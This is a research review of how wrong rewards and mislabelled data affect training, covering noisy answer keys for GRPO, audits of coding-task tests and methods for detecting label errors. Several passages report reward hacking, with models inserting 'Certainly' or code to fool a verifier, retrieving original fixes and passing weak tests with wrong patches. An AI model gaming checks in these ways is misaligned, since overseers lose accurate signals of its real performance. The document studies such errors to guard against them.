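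They therefore used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong keys with these lists, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. When GRPO was trained only on the remaining wrong keys, its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0% lower on competition problems. This was no better than rewarding any answer in the right format. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, starting with a loss of 1.5% when a tenth of them were wrong.

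Zhu and Kang then made half of the keys wrong and tried five modified versions of GRPO, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction given the true noise rates. None of them beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark at once, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3% below GRPO trained with clean keys.

Keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, lowering accuracy to 6.7 to 27.8% below the starting model. Even keys that the model rarely produces can do harm, because it will occasionally guess one, and with 16 attempts per problem, as in these tests, a single match has an advantage of 3.87. When there are no correct keys, the model learns only from these lucky guesses. Yang and colleagues used strings that their model was unlikely to write at all, which probably explains why their inactive noise did much less harm.

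Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 62% of a sample of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries, and corrected them. Five models trained on the original tasks were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction didn't reliably help here either.

### What separates the results

The main difference is whether an error affects one attempt or the whole problem. When Rad and colleagues flip rewards at random with *J* = 0.3, on every problem a correct attempt is still more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one, and the errors average out over many attempts.

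Errors from a wrong key don't average out, because correct attempts at that problem never get the reward. TPR is therefore zero. If 40% of the wrong attempts match the key, *J* is −0.4 there, and the equation predicts that training will make wrong answers more common. If half of a dataset's keys are wrong in this way, the rest are right, and the model is equally accurate on both halves, the average TPR is 0.5 and the average FPR is 0.2. The overall *J* is then 0.3, which looks safe even though half of the problems train the model in the wrong direction. An inactive wrong key gives *J* = 0, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' description of it as wasted data.

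This also explains why the two corrections based on error rates fail when the answer key is wrong. Both apply the same two values to every problem and always give a rewarded attempt the higher one, so they can't favour a correct attempt over one that matches a wrong key. OLR can favour the correct attempt because it changes the key.

| Study | Source of errors | Does an error affect the whole problem? | Result |
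|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random reward flips | No | Accuracy rises if *J* is positive |
| Cai and colleagues | Random flips, real checker errors | Mostly no | Corrections help, and nearly restore clean accuracy under random flips |
| Zhu and Kang | Verified wrong keys, human errors | Yes | Corrections don't reliably help |
| Yang and colleagues | Unlikely strings, the model's current mistakes | Yes | Replacing keys helps a 4B model, but an 8B model much less |

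The studies also use different standards. Rad and colleagues test whether noisy training improves on the starting model, while Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of clean training. The same run can improve on the starting model and still fall short of clean training. However, the studies' findings conflict on whether more training closes the gap. Zhu and Kang saw no further improvement after three epochs, which suggests that wrong labels lower the final accuracy as well as slowing progress.

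Zhu and Kang did not test OLR, and their data would be a hard case for it. Their wrong labels are answers that the model gave before training, so on many of these problems the model may start out more likely to give the wrong label than the right answer. In the active-noise tests by Yang and colleagues, the wrong labels came from the model's attempts during training, so a problem's wrong label could change each time the problem came up. A changing label would be harder for the model to learn than a fixed one.

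A developer can find out which kind of error a dataset has by taking a few dozen problems with trusted solutions and giving the verifier several correct responses to each, written in different forms. If the verifier accepts some forms and rejects others, the error is in the verifier, and it is reasonable to improve it or apply the forward correction. If it rejects every correct response to a problem, the answer key is probably wrong and needs replacing. OLR can suggest replacements, which a person can check before training continues.

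## Whether pass rates and training reward reveal wrong rewards

A task that a language model never passes may have a wrong reward, just as an image that a network learns late may have a wrong label. The task may also just be hard. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, so developers who train coding models often drop tasks the model never passes without checking why it fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what this filter removes by auditing SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 programming tasks from GitHub.

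Each task consists of a project's code, an issue describing a problem, and hidden tests. The model reads the issue and edits the code, and its patch gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests come from the developers who fixed the original problem. Collections like SWE-Gym include a task if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix (the reference fix). This check shows that at least one patch can earn the reward, but other correct patches may still fail the tests, and incorrect ones may pass.

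One task is to fix an issue by raising an error when someone removes a permission that doesn't exist. The tests also require the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which does not appear in the issue, so they reject correct fixes with other wording (a false negative). In another task, a patch to the data library pandas passed every test although it ignored one of the function's arguments (a false positive).

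### How the audit confirmed errors

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged every check that a fix has to make pass, without seeing the task's pass rate. If either model flagged a check, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on them. A task counted as having a false negative only if the tests rejected an alternative fix and the model that wrote the fix considered it a reasonable reading of the issue.

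A passing patch counted as a false positive only if both models judged it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the old code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. The different output shows that the patch broke something that used to work. This rule misses patches that fix only part of the problem.

The models judged the checks of 2,001 tasks and flagged a false negative in 1,091 (55%). Running the code proves that the tests reject a particular patch, but deciding whether that patch is correct still takes judgement. Two members of the team labelled a sample without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with all eight flags on tasks the model never solved, but with only 25 of 37 on tasks it sometimes solved. The audit therefore probably overstates errors in the second group substantially.

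### What a pass rate of zero indicates

To measure pass rates, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, the model they later trained, attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, the model never solved 77 and sometimes solved 435. The table shows what share of each group is flawed, meaning that the task's tests reject correct fixes. The first row leaves out tasks that the team could repair by adding the missing requirement to the issue. The human labels come from a separate study and cover the larger pool the sample came from.

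| How "flawed" is defined | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Audit verdict, not repairable | 74% | 20% |
| The same, confirmed by both models | 68% | 13% |
| Audit verdict, including repairable tasks | 83% | 28% |
| Human labels | 61% | 21% |

The contrast holds under every definition and among tasks with the same number of tests, so a pass rate of zero is good evidence of a wrong reward.

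The results of repairing tasks support this reading. On 154 tasks with a repaired issue, the model's passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while passes on unchanged tasks stayed the same when measured again. In the example with the missing error message, adding one sentence raised the passes from zero to seven.

Eight attempts are too few to distinguish an impossible task from a difficult one, so the team gave the tasks in the larger pool that the model had never solved 16 more attempts with a bigger budget. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those the model now solved at least once.

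Dropping never-solved tasks from the sample of 512 removes 57 flawed tasks and 20 others. It leaves 85 flawed tasks in place, so this filter finds 40% of the flawed tasks. That percentage depends on the share of never-solved tasks, which the team limited to 15% in the sample. In the pool, where never-solved tasks made up 54%, the same filter would remove about four fifths of the flawed tasks, along with roughly 220 that have no such error.

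### Errors that reach the training signal

The number of flawed tasks a filter removes matters less than how much those tasks affect training. Zhang and colleagues trained on the 512 original tasks three times, which produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts. Rewards differed within 2,365 of these groups, so those groups contributed to the gradient.

| Flawed tasks | Share of the 512 tasks | Groups that carry gradient | Share of all such groups |
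|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 11.1% | 21 | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved | 16.6% | 461 | 19.5% |

Dropping never-solved tasks therefore removes only 21 (4%) of the 482 flawed groups that produce a gradient. It removes errors that resemble the inactive wrong keys of Yang and colleagues and keeps those that resemble the active ones.

One such task is to add a warning when someone uses an outdated type of input. The task description doesn't specify the warning's wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence from pandas. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and got the reward, and four others failed only because of the wording. Training therefore encourages the model to reproduce the original wording, which is irrelevant to fixing the issue.

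Some attempts on flawed tasks fail because they are wrong, so not every group on those tasks is harmful. The team could remove all the flagged checks and rerun the tests on 20 sometimes-solved tasks. About 30% of the unrewarded attempts then passed, and 26 of the 49 groups that carried gradient contained at least one of them. If those tasks are typical, the flagged checks changed a reward in about a tenth of all gradient-carrying groups, rather than a fifth. However, the 19.5% figure excludes tasks whose issue the team could repair, which remain unrepaired in the original set.

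### False positives at every pass rate

Pass rates are even less useful for finding false positives, because a wrong patch that passes raises the pass rate just as a correct one does. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different passing patches on audited tasks and confirmed that 26% were false positives. The share was between 19% and 36% at every pass rate, so there was no group of tasks that a filter could target. More than half of the tasks with a passing patch had at least one false positive.

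Another 37% of the patches remained undecided, including 172 that both models judged wrong but where no script confirmed the error. The true share could therefore be well above a quarter. It could also be lower, since one human reviewer agreed with only 10 of 15 confirmed false positives and the other with only 12.

High pass rates don't single out tasks with weak tests either. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that models passed flagged tasks 63.5% of the time and other tasks 25.7% of the time. But of the 39 tasks that models could pass, 35 had tests that accepted a wrong patch, so the difference mostly reflects whether models can pass a task at all.

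### Training on audited and filtered tasks

To find out whether the errors matter, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three random seeds per set. Each run lasted 80 steps, or two and a half passes over the data.

- The original set is the sample described above.
- The filtered set replaces its 77 never-solved tasks with further sometimes-solved ones.
- The audited set contains only tasks that passed the audit, 42 of them with a repaired issue, and has the same mix of difficulty as the original set.
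- The hardened set is the audited set with 493 new tests against false positives, which cover 143 tasks.

The two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, share no projects with the training tasks. The table gives the average share of tasks solved. The last column is the gain over the untrained model, averaged over both benchmarks, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training set | Pass rate before training | Training reward | Verified | Pro | Average gain in points |
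|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 48.3% | 52.1% | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Filtered | 56.8% | 60.6% | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 49.8% | 57.8% | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 ± 1.2 |
| Hardened | – | – | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 ± 2.2 |

Every run trained on the audited set gained more than every run trained on the original set. If the two sets were equally good, chance would produce that result one time in twenty, so the evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. The filtered set's result is less certain, because one run fell 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set would average a gain of 2.3 points, slightly above the original set but still below the audited one.

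The difference appeared late in training, as it does when image classifiers memorize wrong labels. On 100 development tasks, accuracy with the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while accuracy with the audited set ended at 53.0%. The team chose each run's best checkpoint on these tasks, so the result for the original set already included early stopping.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the audit helped. The audit removed harmful rewards and also replaced impossible tasks with difficult but solvable ones, and the audited and original sets share only 314 tasks. Those solvable tasks supplied 6.9% of the gradient-carrying groups in the audited set, while never-solved tasks supplied 2.6% in the original set. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one model, one collection and one short training procedure.

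The benchmarks also contain errors. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the first version of SWE-bench Pro. The comparison uses the corrected version, but it still depends on the remaining errors affecting all training sets equally.

### Why the filtered set had the highest training reward

The filtered set had the highest training reward, at 60.6%, but the lowest average gain on the benchmarks. Its reward was 8.5 points higher than the original set's, which is exactly the difference in their pass rates before training. Replacing tasks that almost never give a reward with tasks that often do raises the average reward without improving the model.

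Subtracting the starting pass rate removes this effect. The reward is 3.8 points above the start for both the original and filtered sets, and 8.0 points above it for the audited set. This order agrees with the benchmarks, but the comparison is still biased because the tests that define the reward also determine how much of any improvement the reward reflects.

Suppose a model solves a share *s* of its tasks, and the tests accept a share TPR of correct patches and a share FPR of wrong ones. The expected training reward is

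*R* = *s* · TPR + (1 − *s*) · FPR = FPR + *J* · *s*

where *J* is TPR − FPR, the quality measure of Rad and colleagues. If the model solves half its tasks, TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0.1, the reward is 0.45. Removing the false negatives raises it to 0.55, while removing the false positives instead lowers it to 0.40. Both changes improve the labels, and the model is the same in all three cases. If the error rates stay fixed, a 10-point improvement in *s* also appears as only 7 points of reward in the first case, because *J* is 0.7.

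On the 143 tasks with new tests, training reward was about 13 points lower for the hardened set than for the audited set. To find out whether the model had become worse, Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from two of the audited runs, which had never trained on those tests. The reward fell by 13.2 and 14.5 points, so almost all of the drop came from stricter grading. The model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them.

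### Other audits of coding tasks

The Qwen Team (2026) found the same link between zero pass rates and bad tasks in *The Verification Horizon*. They had a language model explore each task's code and judge whether the issue was clear and the tests matched it. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those never solved. Training on tasks that passed this review improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

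The report also gives a reason to distrust some passes. The model looked for existing solutions in about 4% of attempts, for example by retrieving the original fix, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 tasks from three other collections. Every task had passed the usual check. A language model wrote wrong patches and alternative correct ones for the tasks, then ran the tests on both. The tests accepted a wrong patch in 30% of tasks and were too restrictive in 17.6%. The team then ran two comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. When the model solved a task in all eight attempts, they counted it as mastered and removed it from further training.

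| Comparison | Mastered by step 250 | Better on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted tasks, against rejected ones | 35.3%, against 23.8% | Accepted tasks |
| Strengthened tests, against original ones | 29.0%, against 40.9% | Strengthened tests |

The share of mastered tasks was higher for the better training set in the first comparison, but higher for the worse one in the second. Both runs in the second comparison used the same 4,889 tasks, but the original tests let the model "master" tasks with wrong patches. The first comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the audit, because its control set contains only rejected tasks, while an ordinary collection also contains good ones.

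Liu and colleagues agree that dropping tasks the model repeatedly fails saves computation but doesn't improve accuracy. Average accuracy was 53.2% with those tasks dropped and 53.9% with them kept, a difference within the variation between runs.

Training reward can also hide a decline unrelated to wrong tests. After step 250, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified in 200 steps while its reported reward barely changed. The reward calculation counted every mastered task as solved without testing it again. When the team retested those tasks, the model's success rate had fallen from 95% at step 350 to 85% at step 500.

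#### Whether stricter tests help

Liu and colleagues found a clear gain from strengthening tests, though they did only one run with each set of tests. Accuracy with the strengthened tests was 59.1% at step 200, while the run with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable gain, but their new tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks and rejected only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches. Their benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, which could hide an improvement.

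Incomplete coverage can't explain a third result, from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained small models on 250 short Python problems, using either the original three or so tests per problem or about a hundred others. Across five 400-step runs with each suite, training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests. The larger suite removed this inflation but improved performance on held-out problems by only 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7.

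The stricter tests were sometimes wrong too. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, only 48% were actually incorrect. Still, running both test suites on 16 programs per problem before training predicted on which problems such programs would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Anyone with a second test suite can therefore find likely false positives in advance, but should check a sample before treating them as errors.

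### Gains from random rewards

A rise in benchmark accuracy doesn't prove that the rewards were right either. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. If a coin toss decides each reward, the average training reward stays near 50% however much the model improves.

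Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far one step can change a probability, which they show can strengthen habits the model already has. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain to benchmark problems in the model's earlier training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a test of this second explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%.

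The review also reports that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or became worse. But memorized problems may not fully explain the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the outcome, even though the strings contained no problem. The paper concludes that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has.

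Comparing a trained model only with its starting version can make useless rewards look effective. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing training sets with each other. A run with random rewards would be a useful additional control, especially on benchmarks older than the model.

### Systematic verifier errors

Training reward is most misleading when a model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, for which they could compute true accuracy as well as reward. With a perfect verifier, their models improved from about 20% to 90% correct.

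False negatives mostly delayed learning, even in an extreme test where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. False positives had more lasting effects in three cases, though the training reward would look excellent in each. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, it was soon rewarding nearly every wrong answer, and true accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy again levelled off. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

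The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer gives fewer false positives at the start than accepting them on both sides, yet it did more damage. For the accepted phrases, Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended on how common the phrase was before training and whether responses containing it were usually better or worse than average. An average error rate or *J* doesn't measure either of these factors.

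The false positives in the coding experiments didn't spread in this way. Zhang and colleagues' new tests rejected about 19% of passing patches on the hardened tasks throughout training, and the share of false positives didn't grow in the experiment with short Python problems either. A likely reason is that one word can get a wrong answer past the arithmetic verifier on every problem, whereas each test suite has its own gaps. The runs were also short, and a more capable model might find a trick that works on many tasks.

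In the arithmetic experiments, using a correct verifier once every ten steps let models recover from most plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Coding tasks have no such verifier, so the closest substitute is a set of held-out tasks whose tests people have checked.

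## Checking that a filter has found real errors

Hand-checked examples are also the only direct evidence that a label filter works. A filter can separate the losses into two clear groups, and even raise accuracy on noisy validation labels, when most of the labels it removes are correct. Judging a filter requires hand-checking two random samples, one from the examples it flags as wrong and one from the examples it keeps.

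### An audit with 400 labels

Suppose a filter flags 5,000 of 50,000 examples, and reviewers check 200 from each group.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Wrong labels in the sample of 200 | 120 (60%) | 6 (3%) |
| Estimated wrong labels in the group | 3,000 | 1,350 |
| Estimated correct labels in the group | 2,000 | 43,650 |

The precision of the flags is 60%, since 3,000 of the 5,000 flagged examples have wrong labels. Label precision, the share of kept examples whose labels are correct, is 97%, but 91% of all labels were correct before any filtering. Neither number measures recall, the share of all wrong labels that the filter found, which is 3,000/(3,000 + 1,350), or about 69%. Flagging 5,000 examples at random would give a recall of 10% and a precision of about 9%.

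The audit's estimate of errors among unflagged examples is uncertain because it rests on only six errors in a sample of 200. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so between 500 and 2,900 errors may remain. Even if the flagged group contains exactly 3,000 errors, recall could be as low as 51% or as high as 86%. Further checking should therefore focus mainly on unflagged examples. If reviewers checked 800 of them and again found 3% wrong, the range would narrow to roughly 900 to 2,000 errors. Even if a sample of 200 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 675 wrong labels.

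Many evaluations don't check a sample of unflagged examples. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) points out that experts who see only flagged examples can measure a filter's precision but not its recall.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the unflagged sample most. If they wrongly reject 2% of correct labels, they will report about four errors in 200 correctly labeled examples. A second person should recheck every rejected label, and no reviewer should know which group an example came from. In the SWE-Gym audit, people disagreed with about a third of the flags on tasks that the model sometimes solved.

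### Errors in benchmark test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They used confident learning to flag examples. This method compares each label with the predictions of a model that was not trained on that example, and sets a separate confidence threshold for each class. Five paid online workers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged a random sample of the flagged examples. A flag counted as confirmed if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with the given label.

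The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. The share was 15% on MNIST, 54% on ImageNet (2,916 of 5,440) and 90% on AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. Deleting every flagged example without review would have discarded about as many correct labels as wrong ones. The confirmed errors imply an average error rate of at least 3.3%.

Northcutt and colleagues also checked what the method had missed on ImageNet. Experts reviewed one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any, without knowing which was which. They judged 386 of the flagged labels (41%) and 160 of the unflagged ones (16%) to be wrong. There were eight times as many unflagged images as flagged ones, so at these rates the method found about 2,200 errors and missed about 7,100, a recall of roughly a quarter. The team raised its estimate of the test set's error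 rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

That recall depends heavily on what counts as an error. In 91 of the 160 unflagged cases, the image showed both the given class and another one. If only images with one clear replacement label count as errors, recall rises to about 40%. Reviewers need a written rule for images that show more than one class before they start. They also need a way to settle disputes, since the experts initially disagreed on 23% of the images. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds per image, and at that pace an audit of 400 labels would take about seven and a half hours.

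### Why noisy validation accuracy can mislead

A model that learns the annotators' mistakes scores higher on labels that contain the same mistakes. The table compares two invented models, one trained with a filter and one without, on a validation set where 10% of the labels are wrong.

| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled examples: predicts the true class | 90% | 89% |
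| Mislabelled examples: predicts the true class | 85% | 35% |
| Mislabelled examples: predicts the given label | 10% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the given labels | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy on the true labels | 89.5% | 83.6% |

The noisy labels favour the unfiltered model by 4 points, although it is 6 points worse.

Northcutt and colleagues found a similar reversal among 34 pretrained ImageNet models. Correcting the test labels hardly changed the ranking on the full test set. But on the 1,428 images with corrected labels, the high-capacity NASNet-large fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that larger models learn systematic labelling errors more easily.

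The way these images were chosen weakens that explanation. An image was included only if the workers agreed on the class that a ResNet-50 had proposed, which favours models whose predictions are similar to that ResNet-50's. Two software libraries' versions of ResNet-50 ranked second and 28th on the corrected labels, so model size can't be the only cause.

Applying the filter to the validation set as well can raise measured accuracy without any change in the model. If a model matches 800 of 1,000 validation labels and the filter drops 100 of the other 200 examples, accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. The final comparison needs a random sample with verified labels, including the difficult examples.

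### Controls for the trained model

A filter with good precision and recall may still not improve the model. The table lists comparisons that separate the effect of removing errors from other effects of the procedure.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Remove the same number of examples at random from each given label | The gain comes from a smaller dataset, a new class balance or a second round of training |
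| Train on all the data and stop early | The filter only prevents late memorization, which a shorter run would also prevent |
| Train one network with the same total computation | A two-network method gains from longer training or from averaging |
| Report accuracy for every class | A gain on common classes hides a loss on rare ones |
| Repeat each run with several random seeds | The difference is due to chance |
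| Report the final epoch as well as the best one | The result depends on which epoch the experimenter chose |

Random removal has to take as many examples from each label as the filter does, or it won't reproduce the change in class balance. The early-stopped run is often the strongest baseline, as in Co-teaching's results on CIFAR-10. Per-class scores would reveal failures like the two lost classes in the medical-imaging benchmark.

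With three runs per method, as in the SWE-Gym experiment, there is a one-in-20 chance that every filtered run beats every unfiltered one by luck. With five runs per method, the chance falls to one in 252.

A small clean test set gives a more precise comparison when both models are tested on the same examples. Suppose that, out of 1,000 examples, only the filtered model is right on 60 and only the unfiltered model is right on 35. The filtered model's accuracy is then 2.5 points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point, because the models differ in correctness on only those 95 examples. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of nearly 2 points at 80% accuracy. The test labels must not be the ones used to choose the epoch or the cut-off.

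### Which detectors find the most errors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) is the most useful recent comparison for training dynamics. It covers 17 combinations of dataset and label noise. Each detector flags as many examples as there are wrong labels, so precision equals recall and one number gives both. The table shows the share of wrong labels that each statistic missed.

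| Dataset and noise rate | Random flags | Last-epoch loss | Wrong-prediction count | AUM | Margin of averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 80% | 9.0% | 7.6% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 20% | 80% | 13.3% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 20% | 80% | 49.3% | 17.7% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, human majority vote 9% | 91% | 33.9% | 23.8% | 23.9% | 23.4% |
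| CIFAR-10, human "worst" 40% | 60% | 15.8% | 12.8% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 62% | 32.3% | 29.6% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, 19% | 81% | 43.8% | 33.4% | 37.7% | 35.1% |

The statistic in the last column was new. It averages each class's probability over all epochs, then takes the logarithm of the ratio of the given label's average to the highest average among the other classes. In the earlier six-epoch example, it is 0.10 for the hard clean photograph and −0.58 for the mislabelled one. This margin was the most consistent statistic across the 17 settings, but its lead over AUM and the wrong-prediction count is small, so anyone who already records one of those has little reason to switch.

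These results independently support counting wrong predictions, but not *Late Stopping*. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, ranking by the epoch of first learning missed 19% of the errors, while the count missed 7.6%. But Pickler and colleagues stopped training when noisy validation accuracy peaked, and *Late Stopping* needs much longer runs. Confident learning usually did worse than the plain loss or margin at the last epoch. Cross-validation, which requires training several networks, generally didn't help the other statistics either.

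Planting known errors is an easy way to estimate a filter's recall, but it assumes that planted errors behave like real ones. The original AUM procedure uses a version of this method to set its cut-off. It gives some examples an invented extra class and records how the network treats these labels, which are certain to be wrong (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024, *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*). In the table's CIFAR-10 results, the best statistics missed about 6% of errors under 50% symmetric noise and 13% under 40% human noise. Recall on randomly planted errors is therefore better read as an upper limit on recall for real ones.

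George and colleagues designed their benchmark around more realistic errors. The wrong labels in its 19 text and table datasets come either from imperfect automatic rules or from redrawing 30% of labels at random. In the 15 datasets with two classes, redrawing makes only about 15% of labels wrong, while the rules make 3% to 46% wrong, so the two conditions differ in the number of errors as well as their pattern. The benchmark scores ten detectors on how well they rank errors, how balanced the classes remain after filtering, and how well a new model performs after filtering or after relabelling the 10% least trusted examples. George and colleagues included the last two measures because detectors with equal error rates can discard examples of very different value. They don't present the results as a definitive ranking of detectors.

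*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses the same 19 datasets and reports better detection after calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right. The validation labels were clean, so a project without clean validation labels may not get the same gain.

### Whether better detection gives better models

Goswami and colleagues tested whether finding label errors leads to better models. Their benchmark covers images, text, tables and time series, with four kinds of added noise at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. It compares four detectors: AUM, confident learning, SimiFeat and CINCER. SimiFeat compares each label with those of similar examples, and CINCER shows a reviewer a training example that contradicts the suspect label. SimiFeat ranked first at finding errors, with CINCER close behind and confident learning last. But models trained after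 cleaning with SimiFeat, CINCER or AUM were not significantly better than models trained without cleaning.

The team concludes that deep networks tolerate label noise well. The detection scores suggest another explanation, at least for AUM, which probably flagged almost nothing under uniform noise and so could hardly improve a model. Each score averages the F-scores for correct and wrong labels, weighted by how common each kind is, so a detector that flags nothing still scores well. Such a detector would average 75.8% at the three noise rates used, and AUM scored between 75.0% and 76.0% on 15 of 16 datasets under uniform noise. Its cut-off is probably at fault, since the same statistic ranked errors well for Pickler and colleagues.

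The other detectors weren't far above this baseline. Under uniform noise, CINCER averaged 79.0% across the 16 datasets and SimiFeat 78.4%, while confident learning averaged only 53.7%. On CIFAR-10 with no added noise, confident learning lowered the trained model's F-score from 74.3% to 46.0%. The benchmark shows that a poor filter can badly harm a model, but it is weaker evidence of what an accurate one could achieve. Pickler and colleagues don't resolve this, because they assume perfect relabelling and train no further models.

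### Symptoms and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged examples are wrong no more often than average | The network had memorized the labels, or the code mixed up example numbers | Plant some errors and rank them by early losses |
| Averaged statistics find far more planted errors than the last-epoch loss | Late memorization | Use the averages or an earlier checkpoint |
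| The filter flags most of one label | A rare class, or a label that is mostly wrong | Check that label by hand |
| The flags are precise, but the unflagged sample contains many errors | Annotators confuse certain classes consistently | Have experts relabel those classes |
| The flags are precise, but the model is no better than after random removal | Too few errors to matter, or the filter also removed valuable examples | Keep all the data, or relabel instead of deleting |
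| Accuracy rises on given labels but not on verified ones | The model repeats the annotators' mistakes | Choose the model on verified labels |

Clothing1M has an extreme case of what the third row describes. One of its classes has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better than chance on that class.

### When to pay for relabelling

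In the 400-label audit, reviewers would check an average of 1.7 flagged examples to find each error, compared with 33 unflagged ones. Relabelling all 5,000 flagged examples would lower the noise rate from 8.7% to 2.7% if the reviewers made no mistakes, and would keep the 2,000 correct labels that deletion would lose.

Labelling every example several times is a poor use of money. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways to spend 12,000 annotations on language tasks, and labelling 4,000 examples three times each was consistently the worst. The best targeted option labelled 10,000 examples once, then collected two more labels for the 1,000 with the highest loss. Averaged over three models, it reached 81.6% on detecting offensive language and 59.1% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 81.5% and 58.7% for labelling 12,000 examples once. The datasets'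 reference labels gave only 82.0% and 59.6%, less than a point more than labelling once, so relabelling could not have added much.

Relabelling matters more when labels are very noisy. *ActiveLab* (2023) simulated annotators on a robot-navigation dataset with plenty of unlabelled examples, and relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. That threshold comes from a single dataset, so it is only a rough guide.

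The second label can come from the original annotator. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same annotator again about well-chosen examples can reduce errors about as much as hiring several annotators. This assumes that errors are rare and independent, which is reasonable for careless clicks. An annotator who confuses two classes would repeat the mistake, so those errors still need a different person or clearer instructions.

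A reasonable rule is to relabel flagged examples instead of deleting them if the noise rate is above about 20%, or if they include a large share of any class or subgroup that the model needs. The noise rate in the example is below 20%, so deletion is acceptable if the 2,000 correct labels that would be lost are spread evenly across classes and subgroups. If 300 of them come from a class with 500 examples, reviewers should relabel everything flagged in that class first. They can then work down the ranking in batches of 100 and stop when a batch's error rate is barely above the 3% found among unflagged examples.
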